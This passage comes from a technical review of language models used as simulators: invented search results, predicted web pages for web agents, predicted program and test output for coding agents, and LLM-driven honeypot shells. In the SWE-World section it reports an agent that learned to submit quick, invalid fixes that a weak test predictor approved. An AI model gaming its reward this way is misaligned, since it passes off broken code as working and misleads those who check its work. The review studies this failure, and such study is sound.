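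One remedy is to give the simulator evidence as well as the answer. *DeepStress* (2026) uses generated documents to test how search agents handle unreliable sources. It bases its accurate documents on reference texts such as Wikipedia paragraphs, and warns that without such texts, even documents meant to be correct may contain the generator's errors.

### An agent that searches itself

Fan and colleagues removed the separate simulator. In self-search reinforcement learning (SSRL), the agent writes its own search results, much as the agent in *EnvACE* rehearses a tool's replies, and it is not given the answer. A correct final answer in the required format earns a reward of 1, a correct answer in the wrong format earns 0.9, and a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1.

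This only makes sense if the model already contains a good deal of knowledge. To test this, the researchers sampled many answers to each question and checked whether any was right. With 1,024 attempts per question, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced at least one right answer for 87.2% of the questions in Bamboogle, a set that requires combining several facts. Some of these were presumably lucky guesses. The most common answer became only slightly more accurate as the number of attempts grew, so the model often could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

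After training, the 3-billion-parameter Llama agent averaged 35.2 without any real search, and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 43.1. The best ZeroSearch agents of the same sizes scored 34.0 and 41.5 with Google. Fan and colleagues conclude that self-search is better, but its lead comes entirely from Bamboogle. On the other five benchmarks, the ZeroSearch agents averaged 37.8 and 41.8, against 34.6 and 40.9 for self-search. The two methods' Bamboogle scores also appear to come from different sets of questions, since the ZeroSearch scores fit a set of 72 and the self-search scores fit a set of 125.

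More interesting is what happened when the researchers replaced the agents' own search results with real ones, without further training.

| Agent | Own search results | Real search results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 35.2 | 41.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 43.1 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 26.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 30.2 | 46.8 |

The larger Qwen agent gained 16.6 points with real search. It had evidently learned to search and to use what it found, but its invented results lacked the facts it needed. This is the clearest evidence that search habits can transfer even when the simulator's knowledge is poor. The larger Llama agent lost 2.9 points, possibly because real results look different from the ones it had learned to write. Fan and colleagues tested the agents with real search because they accept that an agent's inherent knowledge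 stays fixed under this method.

They also tried using a frozen copy of the untrained model to supply the search results. Training collapsed after about 100 steps, and the smaller Llama agent's average fell to 21.9. ZeroSearch's simulator is also frozen, but its agents learn. The most obvious difference is that ZeroSearch puts the correct answer in the simulator's prompt, which probably explains much of its success.

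### Invented worlds and stored pages

If a simulator has to invent facts, developers can choose questions for which invention does no harm. *Qwen-AgentWorld* uses about 1,000 fictional worlds, each built on a database of 300 to 500 consistent rows. One contains a 2029 smartphone market with real brands and imaginary models. A program computes the correct answers from the database. The agent cannot answer from memory, and it is less likely to confuse what it reads with facts about the real world, a confusion the developers see as a risk of imitating a real search engine directly.

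An agent with 35 billion parameters trained in these worlds improved from 34.0 to 50.3 on WideSearch, a benchmark in which agents gather tables of facts from the real web. The same agent trained with live search reached 45.6 over the first 60 training steps. The simulated engine had instructions to leave full answers out of its summaries, so the agent learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 to 4.0 per task. With live search the number fell to 1.5, because real summaries often contained enough information. The simulated engine was less realistic in a way that happened to suit this benchmark, but opening more pages might only waste time on simple questions.

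In SearchGym, a language model writes about 3,600 encyclopedia-style documents about a fictional world in advance, and an ordinary retrieval program searches them, so a document cannot change between queries. Zhang and colleagues keep a link between two documents only if at least 5 of 15 test queries find the second one. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) also pairs invented documents with an ordinary retrieval program.

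Zhang and colleagues consider ZeroSearch often insufficient for long chains of reasoning. Their 7-billion-parameter SearchGym agent averaged 58.6, compared with 39.9 for ZeroSearch. Their comparisons for smaller models are unreliable because several of the ZeroSearch scores are identical to the exact-match scores in the original ZeroSearch paper, whereas the SearchGym scores come from a model judge that accepts any answer with the right meaning.

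Developers can also avoid made-up search results by storing real pages. *REDSearcher* (2026) built an offline search environment from tens of millions of documents, including Wikipedia and saved search results. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) trained one agent on a stored Wikipedia corpus and another on live Google search, with otherwise identical settings. The live version was 1.88% more accurate, and the stored version trained 13 times faster. A stored corpus also has a cut-off date, but a query about a later event returns old or irrelevant pages rather than made-up ones, such as a page naming the wrong Nobel laureate.

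## Predicting web pages: world models for web agents

A web agent clicks, types and scrolls in a browser to complete a task for a user. The agent can practice on emulated pages, as a model did on emulated search results in ZeroSearch. A language model can also help during a real task by predicting where a click will lead before the agent makes it.

Web agents can take actions that can't be undone, such as spending the user's money on a non-refundable ticket. Others, such as submitting an order or changing a privacy setting, can be almost as awkward to reverse. This rules out tree search, a common planning method in which an agent tries one route, goes back and tries another. Researchers can use tree search on their own copies of websites because they can reset the copy and repeat the earlier actions, but they can't reset a live site such as Amazon.

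Live exploration is also slow. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured 749 to 972 seconds per task for tree search, compared with 68 to 88 seconds for an agent that acts without searching. They used the copied sites of VisualWebArena, a benchmark whose tasks depend on images as well as text. Real sites also have rate limits and defenses against automated visitors.

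### Propose, predict, score, act

The alternative is to explore in predictions. Given the current page $o$ and the user's goal $g$, the agent proposes several actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$. A world model $W$ predicts the outcome of each one, a scoring model $V$ rates how well that outcome serves the goal, and the agent performs the action with the highest score:

$$\hat{o}_i = W(o, a_i), \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i V(g, o, a_i, \hat{o}_i)$$

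The agent then reads the real page and starts again. In an example from Gu and colleagues, an agent on a shopping site considers clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" into a text box. The predicted results of clicking "Electronics" score highest, at 0.8, so the agent clicks it.

After every action, a real page replaces the predicted one, so a wrong prediction can cause a bad click but does not carry over into the next prediction. This largely avoids the compounding errors of an emulator that has to generate every observation itself.

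### Choosing between two pages

In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) first tested whether language models could predict the outcomes of actions on web pages. They recorded people doing 100 tasks on WebArena's copied websites. Each model received a page, the action a person took and two possible next pages, the real one and a similarly worded page from the same recording.

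GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right page from two candidates 54.75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Humans did far better. The test was also hard because the two pages could be very similar. In one example, the action is a click on "Add to Wish List", and both candidates are versions of the wish-list page. A model that correctly expected a wish list would still have to find the relevant difference between two long, nearly identical texts.

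A second test measured how much accurate predictions would help the models pick the right action from ten. GPT-4o succeeded 53% of the time when it saw only the current page and 73% of the time when it also received the real outcome of each action, as a perfect prediction would provide.

### Describing only what changes

Chae and colleagues then trained a world model on about 14,000 recorded steps from the WebArena sites. Training it to predict the whole next page would mostly have given it practice at copying, because most of a page stays the same after a click. The predictions would also have been long, since a page's accessibility tree, a text outline of its headings, links, buttons and fields, averages about 4,000 tokens (word fragments).

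The researchers therefore used a matching algorithm to pair the elements of each page with those of the next, which produced a list of added, deleted and updated elements. A language model rewrote the list as a short description, such as a note that a price had changed. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write this description from the goal, the current page and the action.

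During a task, the agent samples 20 actions and keeps the three most frequent. The world model describes the outcome of each, and another fine-tuned Llama model scores them. The agent needs no further training.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Without predictions | With predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 12.8% | 16.6% |
| WebArena | GPT-4o mini | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| Mind2Web, new tasks | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.3% | 25.4% |
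| Mind2Web, new websites | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| Mind2Web, new subject areas | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.5% | 10.1% |

Mind2Web is a collection of recorded tasks, and an agent succeeds only if it chooses the recorded action at every step, so a small improvement per step can produce a large one per task. On new tasks, the share of correct steps rose only from 62.8% to 67.0%. The gain almost disappears in new subject areas. This suggests that the world model learned more about particular kinds of site than about the web in general, although Chae and colleagues see strong generalisation in the results.

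The WebArena gains were uneven too. With GPT-4o mini, the success rate rose from 11.6% to 22.3% on map tasks and from 3.1% to 8.7% on GitLab, a site for software projects, but only from 18.8% to 19.3% on shopping. The researchers suggest the variety of search results makes a shop harder to learn. Emulators of WebShop had the same difficulty.

Scoring several actions might help even without predictions, so the researchers tested this on 200 WebArena tasks. The agent solved 36 when the scoring model received no predictions and 44 with the trained world model. It solved 35 with GPT-4o mini as an untrained world model, and 29 with a world model trained to write whole pages. The trained world model's eight-task advantage over scoring alone could be due to chance. The result for whole pages suggests that an agent may do better with no predictions than with poor ones.

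### WebDreamer

WebDreamer, which Gu and colleagues built at about the same time, needs no special training in its main form. It prompts GPT-4o to predict, from a screenshot and a proposed action, what will change on the page. GPT-4o also proposes the actions and discards irrelevant ones. It then scores each predicted outcome 1 if the task is complete, 0.5 if it is on the right track, and 0 otherwise. The agent averages these scores over several predictions for each action.

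The researchers tested the loop on VisualWebArena and on two sets of tasks on live websites. They also trained a smaller world model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million interactions that a program collected by clicking and typing on web pages.

| World model | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
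| Qwen2-VL-7B, prompted | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| Dreamer-7B (Qwen2-VL-7B after training) | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |

Tree search did slightly better on VisualWebArena, with 26.2%, but took more than four times as long as WebDreamer. Tree search could not be used on the live sites. The live tests are small, and the gain from GPT-4o's predictions on Mind2Web-Live is about five of 104 tasks.

Chae and colleagues found that the models they prompted were barely better than chance at predicting the next page. That seems to conflict with these results, but their task was harder. Their models had to choose between two similar accessibility trees, while GPT-4o had to describe the main effect of a click and had a screenshot to work from. Screenshots may matter a lot. When Chae and colleagues added them to the input of a small world model, Mind2Web success on new tasks rose from 23.7% to 36.7%.

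The quality of the predictions evidently also mattered. Qwen2-VL-7B without training did not help the agent on two of the three benchmarks, although the agent used the same loop. Gu and colleagues also removed the predictions and had the scoring model judge the actions directly, which gave only a small improvement over acting without a plan.

The gains shrank when GPT-4o simulated two or three steps ahead instead of one. It tended to generate useful-sounding actions that were not available on the predicted page. This made every route look promising, so the scores no longer separated good routes from bad ones.

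Both papers count completed tasks but don't measure how well the agent avoids irreversible mistakes, which was the original motivation for the method. An agent could complete more tasks and still buy the wrong ticket as often as before if its world model is poor at predicting what happens after a purchase.

### A wrong page can favour the right click

Chae and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge what share of the sentences in the true observation the predictions covered. The trained model's predictions covered 43%, compared with 34% for GPT-4o's own predictions. This measure counts only omissions, so false details in a prediction don't lower its score.

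The researchers examined 50 faulty predictions and found that 42% described things that should not have been on the page, such as products the shop did not sell. In another 26%, the model was wrong about how part of a page worked. In one case, it predicted that a search would succeed even though the agent had not cleared the old text from the search box. A further 24% were true but too vague to be much use.

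Task success can improve despite all this because the agent only has to rank its options. Suppose action 1 is really better than action 2, with scores $V_1 > V_2$ if the scoring model could read the true outcomes. Wrong predictions shift these scores by $e_1$ and $e_2$. The agent still chooses action 1 as long as

$$e_2 - e_1 < V_1 - V_2.$$

Prediction errors don't change which page scores higher if they shift both scores equally or affect only details the scoring model ignores. For example, if a user wants to cancel a hotel booking, a predicted "My bookings" page with the wrong hotel, dates and price will still score higher than a predicted page of special offers.

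A world model can predict a page almost perfectly and still mislead the agent. For example, a user wants a refundable ticket, and the model predicts the page after "Book now" correctly except that it omits the words "non-refundable". The agent then books the ticket, which is the mistake the prediction was meant to prevent.

A gain in task success therefore shows that the predictions helped the agent tell some good actions from bad ones on that benchmark. It is weak evidence that the model predicts pages accurately, and it does not show that the model could replace the website in training or in a safety test.

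Even tests of how well a world model ranks actions can mislead. Gu and colleagues chose between versions of Dreamer-7B by checking how often its predictions led to the correct action scoring at least as high as every wrong one. Because ties counted as correct, a world model whose predictions all received the same score would have got 100%. Dreamer-7B did slightly better than GPT-4o on this test (83.0% to 80.9%) but led to lower task success on all three benchmarks.

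### Training on the difference between outcomes

If the agent needs only the differences between outcomes, a developer can train the world model to predict those. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) takes this approach. Its developers searched existing recordings of agents on the WebArena sites for pages that appeared more than once. At 7,730 of these pages, agents had taken different actions, so the recordings contained the real outcome of each action.

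In training, the world model writes a prediction for one action. A judge, the language model Qwen3-32B, receives the prediction and two real pages, one that followed this action and one that followed another. It has to pick the matching page without access to the original page or the action, so the prediction must contain the necessary information. The reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{the judge picks the right page}] + 0.4\,R_{\text{format}},$$

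where $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards an answer in the required format. Training uses GRPO, the method behind Simia's reinforcement learning, with eight predictions per example. There is no model answer to copy, so the world model can describe as much or as little of the page as it needs.

The table gives results on pages held back from training, where guessing would score 50%.

| World model | Right page identified |
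|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to write whole pages | 47.8% |
| WebWorld-8B | 70.2% |
| Dreamer-7B | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained by matching | 80.8% |

The two versions of Qwen3-8B were trained on the same data, so the 33-point difference between them comes from the training method. Writing whole pages can still work, since WebWorld-8B, a simulator trained on far more data, does so and reached 70.2%. The comparison with Dreamer-7B and WebWorld-8B favours the new model because it was trained on the same five sites used in the test, while the other two were trained mainly on the open web. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced Qwen3-32B as the judge, the new model's lead over WebWorld-8B shrank from 10.6 points to 3.3. The test includes no proprietary model newer than GPT-4o, so it gives little idea of how well current models predict pages without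 training for the task.

On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, GPT-4o completed 13.9% of tasks when it chose one action at a time. Proposing five actions and ranking them raised this to 21.8%, and adding the new model's predictions raised it to 28.5%. These figures are consistent with solving 23, 36 and 47 tasks out of 165. More than half of the improvement came from considering several actions, without any predictions. The developers did not run the same test with Dreamer-7B or WebWorld-8B, so these results show that predictions help, but not that training by matching makes them help more.

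A separate test of action ranking covers part of that comparison. Qwen2.5-7B, used without further training, picked the best of five actions 42.8% of the time without predictions, 51.5% with WebWorld-8B's predictions and 54.7% with the new model's. When there were only two actions to choose from, WebWorld-8B's predictions lowered its accuracy from 77.6% to 75.6%.

Predictions need little detail for this task. For a click on a project's "Files" link, the new model predicted a page of file names, folders and navigation elements but didn't name any files. That is enough to distinguish the file list from a page of merge requests. For the same click, Dreamer-7B described a filter for merge requests, which would have resulted from a different action, and WebWorld-8B began by reproducing the to-do list that the agent was about to leave.

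### Practising on imagined pages

Predicted pages have to be much better when an agent trains inside them than when it only uses them to compare possible actions. The agent has to read each page and find something to click there, so errors matter even if every option shares them.

Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, trained web simulators on more than a million trajectories, most of them from the open web. They score each predicted page on whether it reflects the action's effect and whether a judge can tell it from a real page. These scores correspond roughly to fidelity and plausibility, although a language model assigns both. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter agent on simulated trajectories improved its WebArena result by 9.2%.

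The researchers removed from the training data every step in which an action had no visible effect, because slow or failed loading often causes these. But some clicks on real websites do nothing, for example when a button stays inactive until the user completes a form. A simulator that has rarely encountered such clicks may show progress after every click.

*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses pages generated by a world model to train web agents with reinforcement learning. The world model, a fine-tuned version of the open model GPT-oss-120b, first describes what an action changes, then applies that description to the current page to write the next one. This lets the agent practise on full pages while the world model's training concentrates on the changes. Each practice run lasts at most five steps, and a model then judges whether the agent completed the task. Half of the training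 trajectories are real demonstrations.

The agent has 8 billion parameters and had already learned from demonstrations. DynaWeb training raised its success rate from 15.8% to 31.0% on WebArena, and from 28.9% to 38.7% on the live websites of WebVoyager. (The 38.7% figure appears as 35.4% elsewhere in the paper.) An agent of the same size that used a world model only for planning scored 22.4% on WebArena and 25.6% on WebVoyager.

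Training the world model was essential. With GPT-oss-120b as the world model and no fine-tuning, the agent reached 20.9% on WebArena and 28.6% on WebVoyager. The WebVoyager score was no better than without practice on imagined pages. Agents trained only on imagined trajectories tended to do worse than one trained only on demonstrations. About 40% real data was enough for a large improvement, and more added little.

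The world model's errors depend on the kind of change. When an action altered part of a page, its description matched the reference 97% of the time. About 36% of actions led to a new page, and GPT-5, acting as judge, found about 12% of those predictions completely wrong. Together these figures imply a completely wrong new page on about 4% of steps. If the errors were independent, about one five-step run in five would contain at least one:

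$$1 - (1 - 0.36 \times 0.12)^5 \approx 0.20$$

Ding and colleagues got the best results with runs of four or five steps. Shorter runs often ended before the agent could finish anything, and longer ones accumulated too many errors. This limits the method, because many web tasks need more than five steps. Starting some practice runs in the middle of recorded tasks lets the agent practise later stages, but the agent never practises a long task from beginning to end on imagined pages.

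### Code for the state, a model for the words

*Web World Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids many of these errors by using ordinary code to store the facts and apply the rules, instead of having a language model predict the state. The language model writes descriptions, stories and dialogue. Despite the paper's title, its systems are new web applications and do not predict what an existing website will do.

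The state has a part $S^\phi$ that belongs to the code and a part $S^\psi$ that the model writes. After an action $a_t$, the code runs first:

$$S^\phi_{t+1} = f_{\text{code}}(S^\phi_t, a_t), \qquad S^\psi_{t+1} \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid S^\phi_{t+1})$$

The model $\pi_\theta$ therefore receives the new facts and writes text to go with them. In the earlier library example, the code would return 0 copies after the last loan, whatever the model had written in between.

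The model's output also has to fit a fixed structure. In one demonstration, a card game, a player can ask for a card that burns and freezes an enemy. The model returns a name, a description and effect codes from a limited list, and the game's code carries out the effects. If the model is unavailable, the game uses stored cards.

Another demonstration is a galaxy with no practical limit on its number of planets, so they can't all be stored in advance. The code turns each planet's coordinates into a number that fixes both the planet's basic properties and the randomness in the model's text, so a returning visitor should find the same planet. An update to the model could change the text unless the application has saved a copy.

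If the code is correct, these measures prevent missing fields, forgotten purchases and passage through locked doors, but they do not ensure that the text is true. The library's code may store 0 copies while the model writes that the novel is "available at all branches", which will mislead an agent that reads the description. A format check will accept a wrong opening time if it is in the right format. Saved text can also go out of date if the facts change and the application does not replace it.

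The boundary between coded rules and model-generated text can also move. In a demonstration that simulates materials, the model determines what happens when two substances first meet, and the code saves the result as a rule. If the result is wrong, the simulation repeats the mistake whenever those substances meet again.

Feng and colleagues demonstrate these worlds but do not test how well agents learn in them. The design also requires someone to write the rules, which is feasible for an invented shop but seldom for an existing one. An agent about to click "Book now" on an airline's website cannot run the airline's code in advance, so it still has to rely on a prediction of what the click will do.

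## Predicting what a program would output: Code World Model and SWE-World

An agent that repairs software has access to the program's code, unlike one that browses an airline's website. A second language model can read the same code and predict what the program would print, or whether the project's tests would pass.

A program also usually has only one correct output for a given input, whereas a weather API could reasonably return many different forecasts. Researchers can therefore score each prediction against a real run, as they did in EnvSimBench, where emulators used a tool's code to predict changes to its records.

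One reason to predict a program's output instead of running it is that real projects are hard to set up and run at scale. A project depends on particular versions of many libraries, which developers usually package in a container, an isolated copy of the working environment, using a program called Docker. Many projects fail to build in a container, and training an agent requires storing and starting a great many containers.

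### Training on records of execution

*CWM* (2025), from Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, presents Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained partly on records of running Python programs. Each record, or trace, gives the local variables, the line that runs next, and the variables after that line. In one example, `y` starts at 1 and a loop adds `y * i` to it for `i` = 0, 1 and 2. The trace shows `y` staying at 1, then becoming 2, then 6.

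The team traced more than 120 million functions, along with programming contest solutions and tests from real projects. The traces leave out global variables and effects outside the program, so they don't show what happens when a line writes to a file.

The main test of output prediction is CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions written by a language model. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains that the set contains only functions without side effects, randomness or heavy computation, so it is an easy case. CWM's accuracy depended on how much it wrote before answering.

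| What CWM wrote | Outputs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The return value only, in trace format | 58.1% |
| The answer only, in the usual question format | 66.6% |
| The full trace, then the return value | 87.7% |
| Free reasoning, then the answer | 94.3% |

Free reasoning did best but took 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for a full trace.

To measure what the traces contributed, the team trained smaller models with 8 billion parameters. Adding traces raised CRUXEval accuracy from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the score on SWE-bench Verified barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects, and an agent's fix has to pass the project's tests. Predicting what code does and repairing it seem to be fairly separate skills, at least in models of this size.

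*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines CWM's errors. Strings (pieces of text) made up 46% of CRUXEval's outputs but 73% of CWM's wrong answers. Rahmani then tested nested combinations of 15 string operations that CWM predicted with 95.3% average accuracy individually. If errors were independent, CWM would be right about 79% of the time on five nested operations, but it was right only 25% of the time. It made no mistakes with five nested operations on numbers, lists and other types, though this test used only ten programs per type.

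Rahmani blames the way language models divide text into tokens. The characters "-." form a single token on their own, but the tokens for "a-.-.b" do not include it, so an instruction to split that text at "-." is hard for the model to follow.

CWM failed on long runs for a different reason. Rahmani gave it programs that shuffle the values of five variables up to 128 times, and its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mostly because it wrote the wrong next line of the program and then correctly worked out the effects of that line. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, CWM was still 90% accurate after 128 steps. Ordinary software could also supply those lines, at least where the program does not branch.

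### Replacing the container

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies prediction to whole software projects. An ordinary sandbox still opens, searches and edits files, so the agent always reads the real code. When the agent runs a program, a command predictor generates the printed output, any error text and the exit code, a number that signals success or failure. When the agent submits its fix, a test predictor generates a test report and a verdict, which is 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise.

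To train the predictors, the researchers had agents work in real containers and recorded the results. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters on 26,000 examples of command output and 21,000 of test results, half of them passes and half failures. Another model was given the true result for each example and had to write the reasoning as if the result were unknown.

Both predictors also receive the reference fix (the project's own solution to the issue) and a summary of the bug written by a model that had read that fix. These inputs are a large advantage, and a developer with an unsolved bug could not provide them.

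| Test predictor | Verdicts that agree with real tests | Predicted passes that really passed | Real passes predicted as passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1, prompted | 74.0% | 70.9% | 89.1% |
| GLM-4.7, prompted | 76.8% | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Trained, 32 billion parameters | 75.4% | 77.9% | 77.0% |
| Trained, 72 billion parameters | 77.0% | 78.0% | 80.7% |

Training on real results gave the best agreement, but it was only 0.2 points higher than that of a prompted GLM-4.7. The figures imply that about 55% of the fixes really passed, so approving every fix would have scored 55%. They also imply that the largest predictor approved about 27% of the fixes that failed.

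The researchers tested the command predictor by giving its output to an unchanged agent and then running the real tests on the agent's fixes. The agent solved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified with real command output, 60.2% with the 72-billion-parameter predictor and 59.4% with GLM-4.7 as the predictor. They did not test the agent without any command output, so it is unclear how much the predictions helped.

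### Agents trained without running the code

Sun and colleagues then trained agents entirely on predicted output and scored them by running the real tests. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder agent reached 52.0% on SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning and 55.0% after reinforcement learning. Before this training, the model scored 6.2%, though with different agent software. A 4-billion-parameter agent reached 25.6% after fine-tuning and 30.0% after reinforcement learning.

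In the most useful comparison, two agents were each fine-tuned on 5,700 trajectories. The agent trained on trajectories from real containers scored 51.4%, and the one trained on trajectories from SWE-World scored 52.2%, a difference of four tasks. Predicted output was evidently good enough for this purpose. But both agents learned by imitating the decisions of stronger agents, as in Simia's fine-tuning.

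There is no such comparison for reinforcement learning, where the predictors matter more. The paper says its agents "significantly outperform" agents trained with real execution, but the real-execution agent it gives as an example scored 54.6%, only two tasks behind the paper's own agent.

The agent reached the headline result of 68.2% by making eight attempts at each task, from which the 32-billion-parameter test predictor chose the best. The predictor's prompt contains the reference fix and the tests, and the researchers describe no version without them. If they used this prompt to choose among the attempts, the choice depended on already having the correct fix, so I would not expect a developer to get the same gain on a new bug.

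A poor test predictor can also ruin training. In a trial with 4,000 training examples, the predictor's verdicts were right 71.2% of the time when it reasoned first and 57.8% when it did not. When a predictor without reasoning supplied the rewards in reinforcement learning, the agent's attempts became drastically shorter after about 20 steps because it had learned to submit quick, invalid fixes that the predictor approved. Reasoning made little difference to the command predictor, probably because an agent can recover from a slightly wrong error message but cannot correct a wrong reward.

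### A late fee with one wrong variable

Suppose a library charges 20p for each day that a book is late, up to 300p per book. An agent has to add the limit to a function that totals the fees for several books, and it writes this:

```python
def total_fee(days_late):
    total = 0
    for days in days_late:
        if days <= 0:
            continue
        fee = 20 * days
        if total > 300:
            fee = 300
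        total = total + fee
    return total
```

The seventh line should be `if fee > 300`. With books that are 3, 20 and 2 days late, the wrong variable has these effects:

| Book | Correct total so far | Total with the agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days late | 60p | 60p |
| 20 days late | 360p | 460p |
| 2 days late | 400p | 760p |

The project has three tests. Two pass with either version, one using books that are 3 and 5 days late and the other using books that are 0 and 4 days late. The third uses the books in the table and expects 400p, so a real run would report one failure and two passes.

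A test predictor that treats the agent's line as equivalent to the reference fix might instead write "3 passed in 0.02s" and a verdict of 1. This report has the right format, names the right tests and is correct about two of them. But the third test should fail, so in training the agent would receive the full reward for a function that overcharges people.

Stronger models make this kind of mistake too. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether two fixes would produce the same test results, on 170 deliberately difficult pairs. It could read the whole project but not run the tests. When it was wrong, it had typically overlooked a path through the code or a condition in a test, and called two fixes equivalent when only one passed. A more structured form of reasoning improved accuracy by about 10 points but took 2.8 times as many steps.

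The problem grows with the number of tests, because a single failure changes the verdict. The tasks that Sun and colleagues collected from GitHub have 44 required tests on average.

### Long loops and unfamiliar inputs

The best recent measurements come from Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*. They built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs and gave each program a short and a long input. In one case, a loop runs 5 times on the short input and 1,002 times on the long one. Without running any code, models had to predict the output, as well as the values of several variables partway through the long run and again just after the loop.

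| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables during loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 11.8% |

Wrong answers usually followed the required format, so the format did not show whether an answer was right. GPT-5.6 Sol with full reasoning gave about 400 wrong answers out of 1,600, and at most 18 of them broke the format.

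Models clearly make more errors on longer runs, but length may not be the cause, because a longer input can also bring larger numbers, different branches and a longer answer. After adjusting for the type of task, the model and the size of the program's state, the researchers estimated that each doubling of a run's length raised the odds of an error by about 5%, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

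More surprisingly, models predicted the final output better than the intermediate variables. A model that worked through the loop one round at a time would need those variables first. The models may have recognised the algorithm or found a formula for the result. But the questions about variables also asked for several values at once, in a stricter format, which could also explain the difference. Chen and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right.

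*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested models on the CRUXEval programs with changed inputs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99% on both the original and the changed inputs. GPT-5.2 fell from 99.1% to 79.6%, and it was right on all ten changed inputs for only 56% of programs.

Part of GPT-5.2's original score may have come from memorized answers. When the researchers reworded the prompt to mention types and exceptions (errors that stop a program), GPT-5.2 scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the changed ones. A model that had worked out the answers should not lose 23 points because of a new prompt. The researchers also used default settings, so the model may have done little reasoning.

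Exceptions were even harder to predict. With the original prompt, GPT-5.2 predicted the right exception for only 15% of the inputs that cause one, and Gemini 3 Pro for 49%. The researchers suspect that the models made up a normal value because the prompt asked for one. Adding an instruction to consider exceptions, with one example, raised the scores to 81% and 98%. An emulator's prompt should therefore mention failure explicitly, which is the opposite of what StableToolBench's prompt did. However, with the added instruction, GPT-5.2 predicted exceptions in about 4% of the normal cases it had previously got right.

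### Libraries, large projects and time

Chen and colleagues also tested models on one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, using 30 inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and the other six model settings answered none. The routine's code was in the prompt, so missing information cannot explain the wrong answers. One difficult routine is weak evidence about libraries in general, but the result shows that a model can have all the code and still be almost useless as a substitute for running it.

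Nobody has isolated the effect of file size. Chen and colleagues found no consistent link between errors and the number of branches in a program, but they did not test program length. SWE-World's 77% agreement is the closest thing to a measurement on large projects, but its predictor had access to the reference fix.

These benchmarks mostly leave out programs whose output depends on timing, because such programs have no single correct output. Chen and colleagues dropped two programs whose output varied between runs. *ExecVerify* (2026), which tests predictions for code that uses libraries, filters out tasks that involve randomness or files. The published scores therefore don't cover cases like a test that fails only when a server is slow, which developers spend a lot of time on.

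A predictor could at least abstain when its prediction is uncertain. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) proposes a system in which separate models predict the traces of two programs without access to each other's output. Fixed rules then determine whether the traces support equivalence, a difference or neither. The paper acknowledges that a limited number of predicted runs cannot prove two programs equivalent. Still, a developer could run the real tests only when the system abstains, which would require far fewer containers than testing every fix.

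## Simulated Linux shells shown to human intruders

A honeypot is a decoy computer that records what intruders do. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to it, so its owner can treat every visitor as an intruder and study their methods. It also takes up time that intruders could spend attacking real machines. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on honeypots and language models, traces the idea back to at least the 1980s.

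The safest honeypots only imitate a computer. Cowrie, a popular one, presents intruders with a Linux shell that has prewritten replies and an invented file system. It is cheap to run, but it fails when an intruder types a command that has no prewritten reply. Many owners also keep the default settings, so their decoys look alike. A real computer used as bait is more convincing, but the intruder might use it to attack other machines.

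A language model can reply to any command without running it, but its replies must convince a more demanding reader than those of most emulators described so far. The annotators in StableToolBench's "Turing test" compared single replies, whereas an intruder chooses the commands, can repeat them, and can look for the effects of earlier ones. The intruder has no real machine to compare the replies with but can compare them with each other, so the whole session has to be consistent to seem real.

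### Remembering what the intruder did

*LLM in the Shell* (Sladić, Valeros and colleagues, 2023) presented shelLM, which Bridges and colleagues describe as the first working honeypot of this kind. For each command, shelLM sends GPT-3.5 the instructions, all earlier commands and replies, and the new command. It also saves the session, so an intruder who returns the next day should find the same files.

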